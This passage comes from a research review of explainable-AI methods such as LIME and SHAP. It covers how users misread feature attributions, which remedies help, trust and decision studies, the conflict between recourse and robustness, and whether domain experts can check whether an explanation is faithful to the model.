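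Participants who did well on questions about what the explanations covered were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence fell only from 72 for statements that the explanation settled to 67 for those it didn't, although accuracy fell sharply. With feature importance and model architecture, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to the unsettled statement were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. A loan officer's confidence about an explanation is therefore poor evidence that he or she has read it correctly.

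Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand mislead most, and they suggest confirmation bias as one reason. Someone who sees two features change a prediction on a map may assume those two matter most. A clear chart also gives readers little reason to ask what is missing, whereas a confusing one may make them doubt that they know the answer.

The figures support that conclusion only in part. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of the other three types. But the two easy explanations did not differ significantly on this measure from the model architecture, which was the hardest to understand and still misled nearly three-quarters of participants. The unsettled statements also differed between explanations. The statement about BMI and insulin matches what many people already believe about diabetes, so some participants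 may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the chart.

The study didn't test LIME, and its feature-importance chart described the whole model. LIME's bars describe one case and show a direction, so readers wouldn't have to invent one. The 20% therefore doesn't estimate how often people misread LIME. The finding that perfect fidelity doesn't prevent misreading still applies. A developer who raises a surrogate's $R^2$ from 0.90 to 1 has removed one source of error but still has to test what readers conclude. LIME readers may also face errors in the explanation itself, which Xuan and colleagues deliberately excluded.

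### Local explanations and readers who know the methods

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied local explanations that assign each feature a number to be added up, as SHAP's do. They asked whether readers fall for the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand a mechanism better than they do. According to Xuan and colleagues, the participants inferred facts about the whole model from explanations of single cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that people felt they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

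The heart-disease study by Sivaprasad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked 49 people to rate the statement "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" after reading either the reasons for one patient's prediction or a list of every rule by which the model predicted high risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were 0.66 to 0.71 for the explanations of one patient and 0.72 to 0.74 for the full lists, with no significant difference between the two. People felt almost as well informed by an explanation that left out the rules that apply to other patients. Most participants were under 30 and at little risk of heart disease, so patients may respond differently.

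People trained in machine learning also misread explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. *Explanation Navigator* also cites Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of local feature importance didn't consistently match the methods' assumptions. A developer who checks an explanation screen only with other developers may therefore miss misreadings that users will make.

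*Explanation Navigator* also reports what people do when they want information that an explanation lacks. Nine participants examined three explanations of a neural network's decisions about raising credit card limits: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots how one person's score changes as one feature varies. Participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When asked for something it didn't show, they often based their answers on an assumption about how the explanation worked. For example, some judged a feature's importance by the look of its ICE curve.

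Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on details that the simplified display hides. LIME fits this description well, because its bar chart hides the kernel width, the bins and the limit on the number of features. Readers who don't know about these details can more easily make each of the five misreadings.

### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is a sentence on the screen about scope, such as "These numbers explain only this applicant's score, not how the model scores other people or what would change the decision." Xuan and colleagues (2024) doubted that this would be enough, because an explanation leaves out too many things to list and they weren't sure that readers could understand and apply the warnings. They suggested pairing explanations, such as a counterfactual with an importance chart, so that one supplies the information that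 readers tend to guess from the other. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) develops this idea, and warns that letting users explore a model interactively doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

*Explanation Navigator* tested the pairing idea in interviews. After participants had drawn their conclusions, the researchers gave them a dashboard showing all three explanations and a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. Neither the dashboard nor the chatbot reliably corrected the misreadings. Someone who already believes that an ICE curve shows importance has no obvious reason to change their mind after seeing another chart.

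The researchers then changed how the chatbot responds when a user asks for something beyond the current explanation. It now states what that explanation covers and why the user's inference doesn't follow, before offering an explanation that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for local feature importance and for ICE curves. This is the most direct evidence that stating the scope helps, but the statement was specific to the user's question and came with a second explanation, so a fixed sentence under a LIME chart may help less.

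Adding a global explanation might keep users from generalising from one case. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) tested local and global explanations together in a system that recommends research papers. The local explanation showed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a particular paper. The global explanation showed the 80 terms most related to the user's whole feed. There were two studies, each with 30 computer scientists.

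In the first study, 15 people used the local and global versions in turn, and another 15 used both together. People with both felt better able to explain how the system should change to give more relevant papers (p = 0.015 against global alone and 0.030 against local alone), but no result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The three versions did not differ significantly, even before the correction, in whether they helped people anticipate future recommendations, which is the measure closest to the problem of generalising. Across both studies, the combination appeared less helpful than the global explanation alone for quickly spotting papers that the system had wrongly included or missed.

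These results provide little evidence about whether a global explanation corrects a false belief, because the first study mainly recorded how helpful people thought the explanations were. Unlike a loan applicant, users in this setting could raise or lower the weight of any term shown, so they were right to treat the explanation as a guide to changing the recommendations.

Adding a global explanation gives readers a second thing to understand, and they can misread it too. The chart that about 80% of participants misread in the 2024 study was global. In the heart-disease study, people made more mistakes identifying the model's important features after reading a global explanation than after reading a local one. The average error was 0.19 for the simpler global explanation and 0.30 for the harder one, compared with 0.07 and 0.13 for the corresponding local explanations. Part of that gap may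 come from the scoring, since a global explanation contains more features to get right.

Asking users to predict another case exposes a mistake they didn't know they were making. The officer who expected a score of −0.17 for the second applicant would see at once that something was wrong, and the screen could then show the model's actual score of 0.2. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil with a similar effect. People's confidence that they knew how bicycles and zippers work collapsed when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. But the experiment didn't involve a model, and it showed only that people lost unwarranted confidence, not that they gained understanding. Prediction exercises are promising for training loan officers, who will read hundreds of explanations, but less practical for an applicant who will read one.

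### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers now pass LIME or SHAP output to a large language model, which turns it into prose. The prose is easier to read than a bar chart, but it can present any of the five misreadings as fact. For example, a reader who sees "income +0.47" on a chart might wrongly infer that "the model mainly relies on income", whereas the generated text might include that claim outright.

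The July 2026 study by Nanduri and colleagues shows how such a system can invite this misreading. It covers detecting faults in electrical grids and predicting energy use in buildings. The language model receives the type of model, the prediction, a ranked list of features with their directions, and scores for fidelity and stability, but no image of the chart. It also receives a fixed prompt to write about five bulleted sentences for non-technical readers, covering what the plot shows, the key findings, the most important features, the model's behaviour and any worrying patterns or biases.

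A LIME explanation of one case can support the first three points, provided that the text limits them to that case. It can't support the other two, which need evidence from many cases. The prompt asks for both anyway and doesn't tell the language model to answer "this explanation cannot show that", so if it follows the prompt, it will tend to claim more than the numbers support.

How often it does so is unknown, because Nanduri and colleagues report no comparison of the prose with the numbers and no test with readers. Their own descriptions of the charts show that even people who know the method can have this problem. From LIME's explanation of one building, they conclude that the model relies mainly on building type and size. SHAP values averaged over many buildings support this conclusion (2.40 for the residential type, 2.38 for the commercial type and 0.51 for floor area), but the LIME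 chart alone couldn't have established it.

For the same building, they write that "residential" and "commercial" made the largest positive contributions. Each building in the dataset has only one type, so at least one of those bars must represent the absence of a type. A prose version that said "its commercial use raised the prediction" might describe a building with no commercial use. To prevent this, the developer can label each feature with its value for the case ("commercial: no") before passing it on.

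People can also misread the direction of the contributions. For the grid reading that the network misclassified, the researchers write that the contributions seemed to point to a fault. But five of the six SHAP attributions were negative, and together they lowered the score to about 0, which means no fault. A simple program could catch this error by comparing the direction stated in the text with the sign of the total.

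The reliability scores in the input can also mislead readers. SHAP's fidelity score for the fault detector was 1.00, but this score measures only local accuracy and doesn't show that the output is correct. If the prose calls the explanation "fully reliable", an engineer may take that as proof that there is no fault. The paper gives fidelity and stability figures for SHAP but none for LIME, so it has no measurements to support a similar claim about a LIME explanation.

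*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that language models' fluency and confident tone make people feel a matter is already clear, so they are less likely to check it elsewhere. The paper discusses personal advice and includes no experiment on attributions, but a well-written loan refusal could plausibly have the same effect.

Accurate wording can also mislead. Sivaprasad and colleagues used fixed rules, not a language model, to write their heart-disease explanations. Some of the explanations said that a patient was at high risk "even if" the patient was not a heavy smoker. This was accurate, because the decision tree had checked for smoking before reaching its prediction. For the harder explanations, about half or more of the participants left out the feature that followed "even if" when they listed what had mattered to the prediction.

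A safer design reduces the risk of made-up numbers by limiting what the language model does. In *Explanation Navigator*, the model interprets the user's question and picks an explanation method from a fixed set, and ordinary code then runs that method and computes the values. The basic version of that chatbot still failed to correct misreadings reliably. For generated prose, a developer can require every claim to match a number in the input. For the refused applicant, this rule would allow "The lack of a steady income counted against this application" but not "The applicant should find a steady job to qualify", because an attribution doesn't give the score the applicant would have with one.

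### A short comprehension test

A developer can easily copy the method of the 2024 study. The version below uses the refused applicant from the loan example, with LIME limited to one reason. The screen shows a score of 0.20, a cut-off of 0.40 and the line "no steady income −0.23". Readers mark each of five statements as true, false or "cannot tell from this explanation", which is the right answer for all five.

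| Statement | Misreading | Why the explanation can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes about 0.23 off the score of anyone without a steady income. | General rule | The effect depends on the applicant. For someone with low debt, it is 0.60. |
| Losing a steady income makes people like this applicant miss repayments. | Cause in the world | The attribution describes the model's score, not repayment. |
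| If this applicant found a steady job, the model would approve the loan. | Advice | The score would rise only to 0.30, which is below the cut-off. |
| The reason shown confirms that the refusal was right. | Proof | LIME would give the same reason even if this applicant would have repaid. |
| This applicant's debt made no difference to the score. | Unlisted feature | The screen shows only one reason, and low debt would have raised the score to 0.30. |

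Readers would soon notice if "cannot tell" were always the right answer, so half the statements in the test should be ones that can be judged true or false from the screen. For example, "the lack of a steady income counted against this applicant" is true, and "the score was above the cut-off" is false. These statements also distinguish readers who misunderstand the display from those who understand it but infer more from it than it shows. The instructions should tell people to answer from the explanation alone, because a loan officer's experience may give them good reason to believe the statement about repayments.

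It also helps to ask readers how confident they are in each answer, because they are less likely to check a wrong answer they feel sure of. A small group is enough to find a common misreading. If 15 of 20 readers get a statement wrong, the share among all similar readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. That justifies changing the screen, but choosing between two new versions would take a much larger group.

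## Which properties affect users' decisions

Someone who reads an explanation correctly may still decide no better than they would have without it. Whether it helps depends on the decision, and a flaw that ruins one decision may be harmless for another. In lending, a loan officer decides whether to follow one recommendation, an applicant decides whether to contest a refusal or what to change, and a manager decides whether the lender should rely on the model.

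| Decision | Indispensable | Secondary | Error if the indispensable property is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one recommendation | Attribution correctness for this case | Input stability | Accepting a wrong recommendation, or rejecting a right one, for reasons the model didn't use |
| Contest an outcome | Attribution correctness, with no influential feature left out | Exact size of the weights | Leaving a wrong record unchallenged |
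| Change an outcome | A proposed change that the developer has tested on the model | Input stability | Spending effort on a change that doesn't alter the decision |
| Rely on the system | Scope: explanations of enough varied cases | Stability of the lower-ranked reasons | Relying on a model whose faults lie outside the cases shown |

This matching is based partly on what each decision logically requires. The experiments usually vary one property at a time, and some don't vary any property that a developer could measure on LIME.

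### Whether to follow one recommendation

An explanation helps with this decision if people follow right recommendations more often, or wrong ones less often, than they would without it. The attributions must be correct because the officer compares the stated reasons with what he or she knows about the applicant, and would be checking the wrong reasons if the model had relied on something else.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well explanations help users decide whether to trust a prediction, but only with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy and rejected a prediction if removing them changed the output of LIME's surrogate model. LIME identified the trustworthy predictions better than the three methods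 they compared it with. Real users don't start with a list of untrustworthy features, and they don't recalculate the surrogate's output.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied the decisions of 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, five times unaided and twelve times with a recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated the options for each patient, and a choice scored 1 if the specialists considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if among the worst.

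The clinicians averaged 0.357 unaided, and the next table gives their scores with recommendations. The placebo was a sentence stating that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The rules of thumb were prescribing advice, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
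| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The list of features is the format closest to LIME's. Clinicians scored significantly below the unaided average when they saw it with a wrong recommendation. The list itself may not have caused the drop, because wrong recommendations without any explanation already lowered the score to 0.298, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap widely (0.21 to 0.31 with the list and 0.25 to 0.35 without). The clinicians gave no sign of noticing a problem, since their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both when they worked unaided and when they saw a wrong recommendation with a feature list.

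Clinicians lost most of their points by ignoring good advice. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations. The feature list didn't help them recognise good advice. When the recommendation was right, they scored 0.397 with the list and 0.394 without any explanation.

Jacobs and colleagues simulated the recommendations, so the explanations had no model to match, and the experiment can't show how fidelity affects the choice. A survey, *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), describes a test of LIME-based explanations in which people predicted reoffending and income. Seeing the model's predictions made their decisions more accurate, but adding the explanations made no further difference to accuracy.

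Other researchers have tested incorrect explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations, and an explanation could be wrong even when the advice was right. One group read the explanations as text, and another saw them as example pictures. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

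Incorrect explanations can harm users' decisions even after users stop seeing them. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) found that such explanations damage people's own reasoning and knowledge of how to do the task, and called this a misinformation effect. According to Baer and colleagues, participants classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Those who had seen incorrect explanations did worse with the AI and afterwards without it. A lender that uses explanations to train new loan officers would run the same risk.

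In these experiments, the explanations were plainly wrong, and participants could check them against a photograph. But an unfaithful LIME explanation can look sensible. If it lists income and debt when the model relied on postcode, users can't tell from the application that the explanation is wrong.

An explanation that people can check against the case may help them even when the AI is wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports experiments in which people looked for faults with an AI's help, with and without highlights showing where it had found one. When the AI raised a false alarm, people responded about half a second faster with the highlight, presumably because they could look at the spot and see no fault. But the effect of highlights depended strongly on whether the AI and its highlights were right, and they could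 hinder people as well as help them.

### Trust can rise or fall without better decisions

Many studies measure trust, which is easier to record than the quality of a decision. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recorded 286 valid participants' stated trust and how they changed their answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's label on display. The researchers described the second set to them as "very similar" tweets.

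The classifiers labelled 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. Some people saw each tweet with four words highlighted that had strongly influenced the classifier, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The 97% classifier repeated its original label 98% of the time when given the influential words and 74% of the time when given the random words.

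The last column of the next table gives the share of opportunities in which people replaced their own correct label with the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
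| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |

With the 97% classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no explanation, yet they followed its mistakes most often when they saw a faithful one. An influential word gives the reader a reason to accept the label, whether the label is right or wrong. But the 36% figure comes from few observations. The classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so with nine groups of similar size, 36% is roughly eleven people, compared with two in the group without highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results from this measure ambiguous and ask for further validation.

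Random highlights significantly reduced reported trust in the 76% classifier but had a mixed effect on people's labels. People accepted the classifier's corrections of their mistakes 19% of the time, compared with 33% without highlights. However, they dropped wrong labels that the classifier shared 19% of the time, compared with 5% without highlights. A developer who looked only at the trust score would miss that the highlights also improved some answers.

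Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't mislead users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong about 97% of tweets, and anyone who can recognise an insult would notice the errors. A loan officer can't tell when making the decision whether an applicant will repay, so a bad credit model is much harder to spot.

### Whether to contest or change an outcome

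An applicant who suspects a mistake needs to know which recorded facts counted against the application. Suppose an applicant has a steady income and low debt, but a clerk recorded the debt as high. In the loan example, the model scores this record at 0.3, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.40. With the same kernel as before, LIME gives "steady income +0.23" and "high debt −0.47".

The figure for debt is too small, because correcting the record would raise the score by 0.60, to 0.90. But the applicant doesn't need an exact figure to see that the lender has the wrong debt on file. An explanation that left debt out, or replaced it with a correlated feature such as spending, would give the applicant no reason to question the entry, however well its surrogate fitted on average, and the refusal would stand.

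Stability across repeated runs matters more for a formal appeal than for the loan officer's original decision. If the lender runs LIME again for the appeal and gets a different third reason, the applicant may have prepared a response to a reason that is no longer listed. Keeping the original explanation avoids this problem, but it only hides the instability, as fixing the random seed does.

By contrast, an applicant who wants to change an outcome accepts the record and wants to know what to do. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), when engineers give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables, the decision-makers ask, among other things, how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. To answer that, the developer has to run the model on the changed record,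 as explained in the section on scope.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) counts both instability and the lack of anything to act on among the faults of bad explanations. It would be natural to ask for an attribution method without either fault, but Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their paper, *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, starts from three premises:

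- The explanation gives one number per feature, and the person treats these numbers as a direction in which to change the features.
- If some change within the person's reach would bring the wanted outcome, the direction must lead to such a change. This is the demand for recourse.
- The numbers must vary continuously, so that a sufficiently small change in the case produces only a small change in the explanation. This is the demand for robustness.

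For some models, no attribution method can meet the requirements for both recourse and robustness. For example, suppose a lender's model uses only one feature, the amount requested. The lender offers small loans of up to 10,000 and large ones from 20,000, and the model rejects every amount in between. Applicants are willing to change their request by at most 6,000.

Someone who asks for 12,000 can get a loan only by asking for less, because 20,000 is out of reach. The attribution $\phi(12{,}000)$ must therefore be negative. Someone who asks for 18,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so $\phi(18{,}000)$ must be positive. If $\phi$ varies continuously, it has to pass through zero at some amount between the two:

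$$\phi(12{,}000) < 0 < \phi(18{,}000) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(c) = 0 \ \text{ for some } c \text{ between } 12{,}000 \text{ and } 18{,}000$$

An applicant who asks for exactly $c$ gets an attribution of zero, which is a recommendation to change nothing. But every amount in this range is at most 5,000 away from an approved one, so the attribution fails to provide recourse to an applicant who could have got a loan by asking for a different amount. This can happen without a sudden jump in the model, because the score could fall smoothly below the cut-off and rise smoothly above it again.

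An attribution that always gives useful advice must therefore jump somewhere in the range. If it jumps at 15,000, applicants who ask for 14,900 and 15,100 will get opposite advice that is useful to both. This jump would count as a serious fault under the Lipschitz estimate used to measure input stability. So for this decision, useful advice must take priority over input stability when the two conflict.

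The conflict arises only for some models. If the score always rises with income, "earn more" is the right direction for everyone. The conflict also disappears in the example if applicants can change their request by at most 4,000. Those who ask for between 14,000 and 16,000 then can't reach an approved amount, so the attribution can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. A developer can also avoid the problem by replacing the single number per feature with both routes, such as "ask for 10,000 or less, or for 20,000 or more".

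### Whether to rely on the system in general

LIME's three user studies in 2016 all concerned the model as a whole. In the best known, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

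Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

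| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but a planted, visible fault is an easy case. The fault affected almost every photograph, so any few explanations would reveal it. LIME can highlight a patch of snow, but not the sepia tone of a whole picture. Nobody needs specialist knowledge to see that snow isn't part of a wolf. The two mistakes also hinted at the fault, and 12 students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. A credit model that uses job title as a substitute for gender would offer none of these advantages, because job title can look like a sensible reason.

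The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations lowered reported trust even in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. Some of the drop from ten students to three could therefore be a reaction to seeing how any classifier works. No separate group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so we don't know how many students would have noticed the snow just by looking again.

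In another of the 2016 tests, people with no training in machine learning improved the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Ten online workers each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier for each worker and showed each new version to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy rose on web pages about religion that the workers had never seen. Each chain of workers, from first to last, took just under 11 minutes in total.

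SP-LIME, which selects varied cases, led to better classifiers than random selection did. Workers removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection. SP-LIME also improved people's choices between the two newsgroup classifiers in the test described under scope. These comparisons are the best evidence that scope matters for this decision, because they used the same explanation method and changed only how cases were selected. Variation between runs near the bottom of each list matters less, because a fault that affects many cases will appear in other explanations.

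The workers could recognise a bad word because they knew something about religion. Baer and colleagues removed that advantage in their 2026 experiment, which tested whether people can learn from explanations how an unfamiliar AI decides. They showed 200 people with university degrees jagged curves. A simulated AI put a curve in class A if a particular short stretch contained a peak, and in class B if it contained a valley. The curves had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band, to find the stretch that determined the class.

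Each person saw bands that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch of the curve, and any remainder of the band fell beside that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the band | Average correct predictions | Could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
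| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data are consistent both with no loss and with a loss of up to 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold, because accuracy barely fell between 70% and 55%. A simpler explanation is that people's accuracy at 70% was only four points above guessing, so it had little room to fall further. Another drop of ten points, the size the researchers set out to rule out, would have put it well below chance. The results are also compatible with a steady decline that ends at chance.

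Even when explanations were 100% correct, only 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, 11 couldn't name the rule they were apparently using. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the coloured band, not the curve under it, and may not have understood what the explanation was for.

The experiment's percentages don't give a minimum acceptable score for LIME, because a band that covers 70% of the correct stretch isn't equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.70 or a list with seven correct features out of ten. Every group also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

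Showing people explanations of a model's mistakes, and not only of its correct predictions, may help them predict its output. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds, 24 with LIME and 22 with SHAP, on a model that sorted homes into three price classes. In a trial run, people had relied on what feature names such as "crime rate" meant to them instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. People predicted the model's output about equally well with either method. Their predictions improved when they also saw explanations of misclassified homes and of counterfactual cases, and with these additions LIME users did better than SHAP users.

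### What people say they need

Users' questions are a good guide to what an explanation should contain. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) first listed questions that users might ask, in nine categories, and matched explanation methods to the questions each could answer. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM.

In Liao and colleagues' scheme of user questions, a list of features for one case, such as LIME's, answers only "Why this prediction?". Someone who wants to know how to get a different result needs a counterfactual, and someone who asks what could change without affecting the result needs a rule or similar examples. Other categories cover the training data, the output and the system's performance, none of which LIME addresses. Liao and colleagues doubt that the list of symptoms in the LIME paper's flu example meets a doctor's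 needs. Their interviews cover what designers believe users need, which may differ from what users would ask for. Paterakis and colleagues have since compiled 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists.

People's opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 40% of those who saw bands with 70% correctness agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did little better than guessing. Five ratings, including satisfaction and understanding, correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the ability to predict the AI (at most 0.24). When the explanations were fully correct, the correlations with that ability were 0.28 to 0.43. Ratings may therefore be least informative for faulty explanations, which are the ones developers most need to detect.

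Users can rate an explanation poorly without making worse decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes a text classification study in which more complex explanations slowed people down and made the system less usable, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

The 2021 study shows that even knowledgeable users' opinions of a system can be a poor guide to how they use it. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful (a correlation of 0.32) and were more confident in their choices (0.13), but their choices were less accurate (−0.19). Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all.

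## What domain experts can and cannot check

A loan officer, fraud analyst or doctor can tell whether the reasons in an explanation make sense for a decision, but not whether the model used them. An expert who approves an explanation is judging its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. Experts may therefore approve an explanation that misrepresents the model or reject one that describes it correctly.

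| | Looks sensible | Looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model relies on income and debt, and the explanation lists them. | The model relies on postcode, and the explanation lists postcode. |
| Incorrect | The model relies on postcode, but the explanation lists income and debt. | The model relies on income and debt, but the explanation lists the application number. |

An officer who judges an explanation by whether it looks reasonable will accept one that lists income and debt even if the model relies on postcode, and so trust a model that should never have been in use. The same officer may blame LIME for listing postcode when LIME is correct and the model is bad. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) reports that an explanation that looks unreasonable may point to a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. The expert can't tell which from the explanation alone. The expert may also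 be wrong, if the model has found a real pattern that people in the field don't know about.

An expert's approval can reveal little about whether an explanation is correct. Suppose LIME names the right features in 75 of 100 cases, and the model relies on sensible features 80% of the time. Suppose incorrect explanations also look sensible 80% of the time, because most columns in a credit record are reasonable grounds for a decision. An expert who approves every sensible-looking explanation would then approve about 60 correct ones and 20 incorrect ones, so 75% of the approved explanations would be correct, the same share as before the review.

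| | Looks sensible | Looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 15 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 5 |

Of the 80 explanations that look sensible, 60 are correct, or 75%. Of the 20 that look wrong, 15 are correct, which is also 75%. The officer's opinion therefore doesn't help distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. If the model relied on sensible features only 60% of the time, 69% of the sensible-looking explanations would be correct, compared with 86% of those that look wrong.

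### The argument against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing correctness, which they call faithfulness. Their argument has four steps:

1. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output.
2. People can't judge whether an explanation does this. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation.
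3. For the same reason, people can't write down the right explanation in advance for others to compare with. An expert's list of good reasons describes what the model should do, but an explanation must also be faithful when the model is wrong.
4. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either, because an explanation can help people without describing the model.

They support the last step with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though the highlighting never shows what the model relied on.

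The second step is too strong, because someone can know one fact about a model without understanding all of it. If the developer has told the officer that the model doesn't receive the applicant's age, the officer can reject any explanation that lists age. But knowledge of lending alone wouldn't be enough for this check, so the argument still holds for an expert who has only the case and the explanation.

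Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must test plausibility separately from faithfulness, not that plausibility is worthless. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Experts can still test three things that a developer can't easily test without them: whether the listed features bear on the decision at all, whether the wording is clear, and whether the explanation helps with the work. For example, a fraud analyst may not recognise a column name that is obvious to the developer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation criteria, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

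But acceptance is a risky goal if the explanation is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people want to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it decided well. A developer can therefore let experts change the wording of an explanation but not which features it names. If an officer finds "postcode" embarrassing and the developer removes it from the display, the explanation becomes more plausible but less correct.

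### Agreement with medical guidelines

Shah, ten Teije and Volders (2025), in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, compared LIME and SHAP partly by how well they agreed with medical guidelines. They trained a random forest to predict five kinds of breast-cancer treatment from synthetic records of 60,000 patients, supplied by a Dutch cancer organisation. The model's accuracy ranged from 76% for radiotherapy to 95% for hormonal therapy. They took six features from the organisation's guidelines: three measures of how far the cancer has spread, the tumour's grade, the patient's age and HER2 status, a marker that helps determine treatment.

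The guidelines give each feature $i$ a level of importance $G_i$, which is high, medium or low. The agreement score is the share of guideline features for which the explanation matches that level:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i I_i, \qquad I_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_i \text{ is high and the attribution is above 0} \\ 1 & \text{if } G_i \text{ is low and the attribution is 0} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

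SHAP had a higher median score than LIME for all five treatments, and Shah and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations agree better with the guidelines. But the scoring formula doesn't use the model's output. If the guidelines rated all six features as high, a program that gave each feature an attribution of 0.1 for every patient would get a perfect score of 1 without running the model.

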